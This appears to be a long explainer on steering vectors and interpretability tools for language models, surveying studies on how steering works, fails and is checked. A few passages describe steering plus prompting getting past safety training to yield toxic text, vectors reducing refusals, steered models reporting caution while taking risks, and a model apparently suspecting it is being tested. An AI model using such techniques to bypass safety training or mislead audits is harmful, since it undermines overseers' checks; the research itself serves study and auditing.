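Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. No method was best everywhere. The results depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and bad combinations severely changed behaviours that nobody had meant to steer. For most methods, they also rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set limit. But ordinary instructions rarely test a model's morality or its willingness to flatter, so a vector could pass this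 check and still affect both. Even a vector for a harmless trait can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

These side effects are to be expected if the directions for different behaviours overlap. Braun and colleagues saw a mild case in summaries written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Steering toward toxicity made the summaries more negative, but steering toward negative sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic. They suggest that toxic text is usually negative, while most negative text isn't toxic.

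### Which traits can be steered, transferred and combined

Most studies steer only a handful of traits, but Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried 36 writing-style preferences in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, using the same two models as Siu and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions to show or avoid each trait, along with everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. Each model answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. An AI judge removed answers that didn't follow the instructions, and the researchers took the difference of means over all the tokens in the remaining answers. They then looked for the layer and strength that produced the trait most strongly while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

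Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the ten best traits on both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional sentences were among the ten worst on both. Subbiah and colleagues think steering works best for styles that the models already use often and that affect the whole text. Rhyme, for example, matters mainly at the ends of lines, but steering adds the vector with equal strength at every token. Emojis worked well only on Qwen, and onomatopoeia only on Llama.

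The researchers next used the vectors for other tasks, writing emails and summaries from a given document. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly on both models, but tweet style became stronger. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because a different AI judge rated the new tasks on a different scale. Still, the changes varied so much between traits that a vector tested on one task needs to be tested again on another.

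Combining vectors to steer two traits at once was harder. The table shows the results on the original questions. The loss is how far the average trait score, out of 100, fell compared with steering each trait alone.

| Way of combining two vectors | Loss on Qwen | Coherence on Qwen | Loss on Llama | Coherence on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap between them, then add both | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
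| Add each at a different layer | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average them at their tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Scale both to length 1, average, add at layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Scale both to length 1, average, add at layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and only the last two kept the text coherent on both models. This is partly because adding two full-strength vectors moves the activations far from their usual values, which damages the text, while averaging them halves each vector's weight. With four traits and the same overall coefficient, each vector has a quarter of the weight, and most methods produced none of the desired style on the email and summary tasks. A higher coefficient might help, but users would have to find a new one for each number of traits.

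### Other ways to obtain a vector

The failures so far involve particular vectors, most of them differences of means. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) separates the form of an intervention, such as adding a vector, from its training objective, where it is applied and its strength. A bad vector therefore does not show that adding vectors is a bad method, since a better way of finding the vector might fix the problem.

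*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a physics paper that steers a neural network trained to generate data on pairs of muons, calls the difference of means the most common way to build a steering vector in language models and a strong baseline. The paper also warns that the method uses only the average response, so strong individual responses in opposite directions can cancel out.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for preferring the mean to two alternatives that also need only recorded activations. In an ideal case, adding one fixed vector turns every negative example into its positive counterpart, and the average difference is exactly that vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences vary most, which can be a different direction. For example, if two pairs give the differences (1, 0.3) and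 (1, −0.3), their average is (1, 0), the part they share, but they vary along (0, 1), at right angles to it. The other alternative is to train a classifier to tell positive and negative examples apart and steer along the direction it uses. With few examples, that direction can differ from the ideal one, and the resulting vector can be much too short.

Another problem with the classifier is that a direction can be good for detecting a property but bad for changing it. A classifier does well by avoiding directions in which the texts vary for unrelated reasons, even if the model uses those directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) compared a series of directions between a classifier's direction and the difference of means, for truthfulness and sentiment. For a fair comparison, it set the strength of each vector so that all of them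 had the same side effect on 200 neutral sentences. For every model and concept tested, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than to the classifier's direction.

Gradient descent works from the output instead. The program adds a trial vector v to the activations and calculates how unlikely the desired response is:

loss(v) = −log(probability of the desired response, given the prompt and v)

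It then works backwards through the model to find how a small change to each number in v would affect the loss, adjusts v to lower it, and repeats. Because this procedure optimises the behaviour directly, it can give stronger control than a difference of means. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), it also makes training more complicated, adds settings to tune and produces vectors that are harder to interpret. Anyone can read the two sets of texts behind a difference of means, but a trained vector can be any direction that produces the right words. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that makes a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He accepts that adding vectors works well in practice, but advises researchers to rely on strong evaluations of what a vector does.

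A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made list of directions. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum

h ≈ b + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₘdₘ

in which b is a constant, the d's are fixed directions, and only a few of the x's are above zero for any given token. Researchers label each direction by looking at the texts on which it is active. To steer, they pick the direction with a suitable label and add it. They don't need contrast pairs for each new behaviour, but they do need a trained autoencoder for the model and accurate labels.

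*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared methods for steering and detecting concepts on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns a single direction by gradient descent, was competitive at both.

A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that this comparison had been unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the directions, the autoencoders came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. This suggests that the list already contained useful directions, but that relying on the earlier labels had meant choosing the wrong ones. The method also loses some of its original appeal, because it needs labelled examples again.

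The two approaches can be combined. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an autoencoder to keep the directions that best separate the positive and negative examples, then calculates a vector. This raised steering success by 4–16% on six difficult concepts, which suggests that ordinary averaging had left some noise in the vectors.

### When prompting does as well

Steering methods in general, like sparse autoencoders, did poorly on this benchmark. Prompting beat every other method Wu and colleagues tested, and fine-tuning came second. The Llama 2 results were more favourable to steering vectors, but those models date from 2023, and the prompts were very short.

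The summarisation experiments help to explain the disagreement because they cover models of many sizes. With a neutral prompt, the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters, wrote news summaries with an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for optimism raised the average to 0.27, a vector at strength 1 raised it to 0.20, and a vector at strength 2 raised it to 0.79. Braun and colleagues found that prompting and steering were about equally effective on larger models. Both methods improved with size, but prompting improved more, presumably because larger models are better at following instructions. Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries.

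When a model is capable and a sentence can describe the behaviour, a prompt usually works as well as a vector and takes less work, because it needs no examples, no search for the right layer and no access to the model's activations. Steering is easier to justify when the model is small, when the user wants to adjust the strength in fine steps, or when the model doesn't follow the instruction.

Combining a prompt with a steering vector can be more effective than using either alone. On Gemma 3 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 with a suitable prompt shifted sentiment about as far as a vector alone at 1.5. The combination damaged the text more than the same vector without the prompt, but because it needed less strength, it still gave the best balance between control and quality. It also got past some of the safety training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither a prompt nor a moderate vector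 alone produced much toxic text, but the two together did, and the summaries remained readable.

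## One vector that produces four behaviours

Researchers also use steering vectors as evidence about what a model represents. If adding v makes the model show behaviour B, they conclude that v is the model's direction for B. For instance, if a vector makes GPT-2 write about weddings, they might call it the wedding direction. The four-task vector that Hewitt trained in November 2026 is a problem for this inference, because the same reasoning would give one direction four different meanings.

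### From "v causes B" to "v represents B"

A steering experiment is a causal test, but its result applies only to the layer, strength and prompts tested. Saying that v represents B also implies that the model's activations move along v without steering when it processes text about B, and that later layers respond to v in the same way at other strengths and when other concepts are present.

Olah thinks the two most important parts of the linear representation hypothesis are what he calls "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition". These two parts fill this gap.

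Olah illustrates intensity as scaling with a text that might be about Monday, which gives a smaller component along the Monday direction than a text that clearly is. Doubling the vector should therefore represent Monday more strongly, and never something unrelated. Olah allows that some features might only be on or off, such as the recognition of a memorised passage.

Under composition as addition, feedback in an informal style is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style.

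The slogan "concepts are directions" combines different claims. Park and colleagues separate them formally, giving one definition of a concept's direction for the vectors a model uses to score possible next words and another for the state it computes from a text. They prove that the first is connected to reading a concept with a linear classifier and the second to steering. A direction that works well for reading a concept and one that works well for changing it are therefore different objects by definition, and treating them as the same requires further argument.

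*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes storing features linearly from reading them out linearly. Suppose a model has m features, of which at most k are active at once. Classical results show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to store them if the decoder can be non-linear. A model could therefore store its features as a plain sum while later layers process that sum non-linearly. The effect of a steering vector depends on those layers as well as on the vector.

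### Four tasks at four strengths

Hewitt trained his vectors by gradient descent, using an objective that rewards the desired responses and includes a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and such a penalty normally discourages a vector from changing the model's predictions more than necessary.

One of the four tasks is to answer with negative sentiment, as judged by another language model. A typical request in the training data asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop and is paired with a negative answer. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in a companion study, but switched because the model's ordinary answers are already slightly positive.

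The result is one direction v and four coefficients α. Adding αv steers the model toward only one of the four tasks, a different one for each coefficient. Changing the vector's length therefore changes which behaviour appears, which contradicts the assumption that scaling a vector only changes a behaviour's intensity.

It isn't mysterious that a neural network can do this. Many networks use units that output max(0, x), which is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that later layers combine five such units into scores for two behaviours, A and B:

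A = max(0, α) − 2 max(0, α − 1) + max(0, α − 2)

B = max(0, α − 2) − 2 max(0, α − 3) + max(0, α − 4)

| Coefficient α | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tried only α = 1 would call v the direction for A, and one who tried only α = 3 would call it the direction for B. Neither would see anything wrong in their experiment. This five-unit example shows that one vector can produce different behaviours at different strengths. Real models have many thousands of units after the layer where the vector is added, and the processing behind Hewitt's result may be nothing like this example.

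### Two vectors whose sum does a third thing

Hewitt's other experiment showed that adding two steering vectors does not always combine their effects. He trained v₁ to steer the model towards one task and v₂ towards another, and each worked when added alone. When he added v₁ + v₂, the model did a third, unrelated task instead of either one.

Researchers already knew that combined vectors often work poorly. Subbiah and colleagues lost much of each style when they steered for two at once, and *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes interference and worse fluency as common results of simply combining vectors. Those failures are compatible with the linear picture, since the directions might overlap or the total push might be large enough to make the text incoherent. Neither explanation works well for a sum that steers selectively toward a specific third task.

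Again, a few units are enough. Let a and b be the amounts of v₁ and v₂, and let the scores for the three tasks be max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a) and max(0, a + b − 1). Adding v₁ alone (a = 1, b = 0) raises only the first score above zero, and adding v₂ alone (a = 0, b = 1) raises only the second. When both are added (a = b = 1), the first two scores are 0 and the third is 1.

### Whether a trained vector is a fair test

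One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. He used gradient descent to find a vector with a strange property, and it could adjust thousands of numbers to meet only a handful of conditions. The vectors may push the model into states that no ordinary text produces. If so, we can learn from them what the network can be made to do, but little about how it normally works.

A difference of means looks better in this respect because it comes from activations the model computed on real texts. Nobody searched for a vector that would force a particular output, so there was less opportunity to exploit a quirk of the later layers. Hewitt cites a 2026 post by Africa that gives intuitions, partly based on naturalness, for why such vectors should work, and he grants that this reasoning has some merit.

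But he rejects the objection as a whole, because he sees no reason to call a difference of means, or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, more natural than a trained vector. An average of many activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too, and need not resemble any single activation. He adds that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text, though the evidence from other comparisons is mixed. He thinks a formal definition of naturalness may well exist that excludes his counterexamples, but that anyone who considers the distinction essential should provide one and show that it does.

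Hewitt is right that "natural" needs a definition, and some simple definitions don't support the objection. If a natural state is one that some prompt can produce exactly, then the theorem of Mishra and colleagues rules out practically all steered states, including those made with a difference of means. A looser definition might count a steered activation as natural if it stays within the range that ordinary text covers. Naturalness would then be a matter of degree, and steering with a difference of means could also fail the test at a high coefficient.

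Good steering performance doesn't show that a vector is natural. A vector could be excellent at producing B because it works through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors on a single example each and found that they could control safety-relevant behaviour in several models (*One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*). So a trained vector can work on prompts other than the one it was trained on, though this doesn't establish that it has one meaning at every strength.

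Hewitt shows that directions that behave this way exist in common language models, for ordinary steering tasks. How often a difference of means behaves this way is still an open question, so a researcher who relies on one has to check whether it does.

### Some directions or all of them

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) separates the weak hypothesis, that some concepts are represented linearly, from the strong one, that all of them are. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement. Hewitt acknowledges that his experiments don't challenge the weak hypothesis. He criticises the habit of treating linearity as reliable enough to build interpretability and safety work on.

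Plenty of evidence supports the weaker claim. Adding vectors often changes behaviour as intended, and linear classifiers often detect concepts in activations accurately. *DL models are secretly linear* (2023) argued that real networks are very far from the worst case and that researchers should exploit this structure. Mathematical models of training also suggest that gradient descent on next-word prediction can favour linear representations.

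The best-known evidence against the stronger claim comes from the days of the week. The interpretability company Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. In its work on *manifold steering*, the days form a circle, both in the model's activations and in the probabilities of its answers. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear classifier can still tell the days apart, but no single direction corresponds to "later in the week".

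Suppose the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, and we steer with v, the step from Monday to Tuesday. Adding v once to Monday gives Tuesday. Adding it twice gives a point outside the circle that is slightly closer to Wednesday than to Tuesday. With larger coefficients, the nearest day is still Wednesday and never Thursday, because adding v moves the point along a straight line instead of around the circle.

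In recurrent networks, an older design, a vector's length can carry a different kind of information. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences, and the networks learned to mark each item's position by the length of its vector. Nobody searched for this structure, so the naturalness objection doesn't apply. But these networks are far simpler than a language model, so Hewitt wanted an example from a large one.

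Many directions can also produce one behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that make a small Qwen model write code. These are unlikely to be weak copies of a single true code direction d. The cosine measures how closely two vectors align, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. For vectors at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosines with d can add up to at most 1. With 800 vectors, the average square is therefore at most 1/800, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.035. A random direction in this model's 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.022 with d, so on average the vectors can align with d only slightly more than random directions do. Averaging the vectors should have made even a small shared part stand out, but the average didn't steer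 well.

Hundreds of vectors cause the model to write code, and at most a few of them can lie close to whatever direction it uses when a user asks for a program. Calling a vector that produces behaviour B "the direction for B" can therefore be misleading, because "the" implies that there is only one.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested the inference on a larger scale. If a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should split it into directions that include the concept's own. Shukla tested 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The matching direction ranked in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and no method did significantly better than chance at any layer.

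This failure could come from the autoencoder. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that researchers who rely on the existing labels can pick the wrong autoencoder directions. If the label "weddings" is on the wrong direction, a good wedding vector will fail Shukla's test. Still, the result shows that two popular ways of finding a concept inside a model rarely agree, so at most one of them can be finding the concept that the label names.

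### Risk in words and risk in choices

So far B has been a single behaviour. But a name like "risk-taking" covers at least two, the self-reports and the choices that Kocielnik and colleagues compared in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The models played two games from psychology that tested their behaviour. In one, the player turns over cards for a reward and risks hitting a loss. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. The models also described themselves in two questionnaires, one about willingness to do risky things and one about general personality, with the latter scored against a profile typical of human risk-takers.

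The nine methods for making a vector fall into four groups based on their starting material. The first group uses instructions to take or avoid risk in one of the games. The second uses the model's own decisions, comparing situations where it chose more risk with those where it chose less. The third uses descriptions of people who like risk, and the fourth uses broad personality profiles with no mention of risk.

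Each vector was added and subtracted at the same strength, and the difference between the two outcomes is its swing. The team also measured the swings of eight random directions per model and divided by their standard deviation:

effect = swing of the vector / standard deviation of the random swings

An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 of these units from the random average, in the intended direction. The table gives the median effects.

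| Material for the vector | Effect on choices in the games | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own decisions | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 game tests. They made the models describe themselves as bolder but didn't change how they played. Vectors from the models' own decisions passed in all 16 game tests but had little effect on the questionnaires. Raising the strength didn't make either kind work reliably on both questionnaires and games.

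Only the instruction vectors seemed to move both. But one of the instructions told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so the vector might represent choosing large numbers and have little to do with risk. The team identified twelve directions that represent such shortcuts, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them from the steering vectors. After this, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on the games, while the vectors from the models' own decisions kept 74%. The instruction vectors also no longer passed the threshold at any strength tested.

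Even those vectors probably don't represent risk-taking in general. A vector made from one game kept only 7% of its effect on the other, so "more cards in this game" describes it better than "risk-taking".

The team also added together two vectors, one that shifts a model's choices and one that shifts its self-report. When both pointed toward more risk or both toward less, the models' self-reports and choices shifted in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the team reversed the self-report vector, self-reports and choices shifted in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. A steered model can therefore describe itself as cautious while taking more risk, which is a serious weakness in any audit that relies on questionnaires.

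These combinations also support the linear picture. The two directions were close to right angles, and adding them mostly gave the sum of their effects, which is what composition as addition predicts. Hewitt's sum did not behave this way, so whether vectors compose has to be tested for the particular vectors.

The study covers one trait. Each game result comes from a single decision, so the study doesn't show how a steered agent would behave over a long task.

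### Controls for a causal claim

Anyone who claims that v represents B should test several positive and negative coefficients and read the text at each one, rather than rely only on a score for B. In the five-unit example above, a judge that rated only behaviour A would give the text at α = 3 a score of zero and miss B, and the researcher would probably conclude that the vector had become too strong.

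Adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer shows how much of a steering vector's effect any disturbance would cause. The comparison has to use the outcome named in the claim. Turner and colleagues' random vector changed GPT-2's probabilities more in total than their anger vector did, but only the anger vector made the text angry.

If v carries one component of the model's state, as claimed, it should also work in combination with vectors for other concepts. The researcher can add them together and check that B still appears, along with the other concepts and nothing unrelated. This is the least common of the tests, but Hewitt's second experiment makes it the hardest to justify skipping.

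B needs more than one measure. If the claim is about what the model does, at least one of them should measure its actions. A second task helps separate a general trait from a habit in one game. Removing likely shortcuts from the vector also helps, although researchers can only remove the ones they think of.

The results are harder to interpret when researchers remove directions from the model's activations instead of from the vector. When Kocielnik and colleagues did this with their twelve shortcut directions, steering had almost no effect on the questionnaire answers, while removing the same number of random directions left 99% of the effect. The steering may have worked through the shortcuts, but the removal also changed the unsteered models' answers, so it may instead have damaged the models' ability to fill in a questionnaire.

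## Finding out what an unknown direction means

In most of the experiments so far, researchers started with a behaviour and looked for a vector that produces it. Sometimes people start with a direction instead and have to work out what it means. A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of unnamed directions, fine-tuning can write a direction into a model's weights, and someone who downloads a vector may have only its description to rely on.

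To find out what an unknown direction means, researchers usually collect texts whose activations extend far along it and write a label that fits those texts. They then add the direction to the model's activations on unrelated prompts and check whether the output fits the label. If it doesn't, they revise the label and try again.

The reading step shows which inputs produce the direction, and the adding step shows what the later layers do with it. The two results can differ, since a direction might be active on every text about wine and still make the model write about France when added. A label is therefore better supported if it passes both tests than if it passes only one.

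### Sparse autoencoders and Golden Gate Claude

Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's list, usually called a feature, has one direction for reading and another for writing. In a common design, the strength of feature i is

xᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is the reading direction and cᵢ is a constant. The writing direction is the dᵢ that xᵢ multiplies when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation, so turning a feature up by hand is a form of activation addition.

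In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They found millions of features, including one that was active when the model processed a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The neighbouring features fitted this interpretation. According to Anthropic, they included features for Alcatraz Island, the 1906 San Francisco earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in the city.

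Anthropic reported that when the researchers turned the feature up, the model's replies began to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge. The company briefly let the public try this version, called Golden Gate Claude. The programmer Simon Willison describes in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) how he asked it for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion in its reply was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that the name suited the bird's orange colour.

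This was good support for the label because the label was based on the model's inputs and correctly predicted something about its outputs. The prompt can't explain the result, since pelicans have little to do with bridges.

But the demonstration tested only large amounts of the direction. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique published that spring, objects to naming features after the texts that activate them most. It points out that when the bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The label describes the strongest activations, but weaker ones are far more common. Golden Gate Claude is therefore little evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

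A sparse autoencoder also helps only with directions that are among its features or can be built from them. In Shukla's test, it almost never matched a steering vector to the right feature. A person or another model still has to label the features.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts, but over the past year had shifted towards monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour. Such investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted, which is easier to study with a tool whose output is in words.

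### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder does this with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and calculates an activation from them. If the result is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the quality as

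fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance between original and reconstruction) / (average squared distance between original and mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The program feeds an activation to the verbalizer by substituting it for one token's embedding in a fixed prompt. An untrained copy has never received this kind of input and produces nonsense, so the team began with ordinary supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each snippet. The team trained both copies on these descriptions, which brought the score to about 0.3–0.4.

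The next stage was reinforcement learning. The verbalizer received a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor reproduced the original activation from its explanation, and the reconstructor trained on the same explanations. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6–0.8.

This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

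The reconstructor also makes it possible to check an explanation by steering. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and made a steering vector from the difference:

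v = reconstruction from the edited text − reconstruction from the original text

They added v only at the line break. When v was at least half as long as the activation there, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector may simply have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the explanation at one token of the formula so that it described a penalty for even numbers, and added the resulting vector at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often than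 it did with a random vector, and every reply was still a number. The edit changed the reward described in the explanation but contained no request for an odd number, so its effect must have passed through the model's later processing. However, the result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt affect how often the model gives an even number, and the experiment apparently doesn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

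The explanations also contain many false details, and more training did not reduce these errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente's team found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

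Claims about what a model was planning or suspecting are harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text. One example is the team's report that Opus 4.6 had unspoken suspicions of being tested. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation did not contain.

The method also takes a lot of compute, which limits its use. Training the autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token becomes impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens.

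### Writing text that activates a direction

A description has to be judged by a person or another model, but a text that is supposed to activate a direction can be tested by running the original model on it. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, built a tool around this difference. Their maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) takes a direction v and writes a text x. The score of the text is

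s(v, x) = the highest cosine between v and the activation at any token of x

The traditional way to find texts that strongly activate a direction is to search a large collection and keep the best matches. But if nothing in the collection activates it strongly, the best match may be misleading.

The MAEM begins as a copy of the model under study, in this case Qwen3.6-27B, and receives the direction through a placeholder token. It first learns from examples that pair activations with the text that produced them, and autoencoder directions with the texts that activate them most. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for high scores. Neither stage needs labels for what a direction means.

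On activations from passages held out of training, a single MAEM text reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match from a search of 10 million tokens of web text reached 0.60. The researchers subtracted the mean activation first, because otherwise even unrelated texts score fairly high. An independent model assigned the MAEM texts slightly higher probability than the original passages, so the high scores did not come from gibberish.

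They also tried 512 features from a sparse autoencoder that had played no part in the training. The best of eight texts activated 89% of them, and for about 30% it did so more strongly than anything in the 10 million tokens. After 64 attempts, 6.5% of the features had still not been activated. Many of these were rare, and others depended on position. The MAEM failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those for topics. A single direction may not contain enough information about the surrounding text on which such features depend. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that, if so, natural language autoencoders will also do poorly on these features.

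The most relevant test used steering vectors whose meaning was already known. One set contained a vector for each of 334 concepts, calculated as the difference between the mean activations on 48 positive and 48 negative texts. The other contained 119 vectors trained to produce behaviours described in pairs of statements. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw eight texts from each method and chose the concept from ten options.

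| What the judge read | Correct, difference of means | Correct, trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from the MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Explanations from a natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Summary of a ranked list of tokens (the J-lens) | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Best matches in 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Real texts with the concept, for comparison | 99.4% | 99.2% |
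| Texts from the untrained copy, for comparison | 19.5% | 13.2% |

The MAEM and the natural language autoencoder did about equally well. For the first set, the judge chose correctly from ten options 93.7% of the time after reading one MAEM text. An auditor without a list of options would probably be less accurate, because naming a concept unprompted is harder than choosing one.

For the trained vectors, adding the vector and reading what the model wrote (the steered model row) worked as well as either of the new tools. The new tools may be more useful when the behaviour doesn't show up on the prompts an auditor tries.

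A forward pass can confirm that a text activates the direction, but not that the label someone takes from the text is correct. Suppose a feature is active on all bridges, and most active on one of them. A tool that looks for the strongest activation will keep writing about that bridge, so the label will be too narrow. Something like this happened when another model wrote descriptions from the MAEM's texts. A judge using these descriptions recognised only 38% of the new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on search results. The MAEM's texts are also repetitive. By one measure, eight of them amount to only about 2.2 distinct texts.

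Another limitation of both new tools is that they rescale the vector before reading it, so they produce the same kind of answer for v, 2v and 3v. Hewitt showed that one direction can steer a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, so a label from either tool needs checking at every strength someone intends to use.

### Neurons as steering vectors

The tools above need a lot of training, but a model also comes with directions of its own. The MLP in each layer contains thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum:

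MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Each neuron i has a fixed vector wᵢ and an activation aᵢ that depends on the text. A neuron is therefore like a steering vector whose coefficient the model sets according to the text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this view to look for neurons that could be useful in safety work.

Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), the same researchers looked at what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. One neuron in layer 28 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model responds to a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and to another about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, the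 neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An existing automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The sign also matters. In the John examples, the activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w, and a researcher who tested only +w would miss its effect.

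A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a given purpose using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatically generated description and the tokens associated with its vector. The chosen vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

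Two weeks earlier, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) had come to a similar view of neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a description, a judge could predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because even the label "Golden Gate Bridge" for a general bridge neuron would separate its passages from random ones. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Most neurons had a single main function, but a short label can miss a neuron's rarer functions. For example, one neuron for Colorado occasionally has to do with tornadoes.

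Steering without the reading step can produce uninformative labels. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and down, one at a time, and asked "Who are you?" In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. That reply is weak evidence that the neuron represents smallpox, because the added vector could be longer than a typical activation, the project used only one prompt, and about a third of replies under strong pushes changed when the software processed them in different batches. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 came back in repeated runs.

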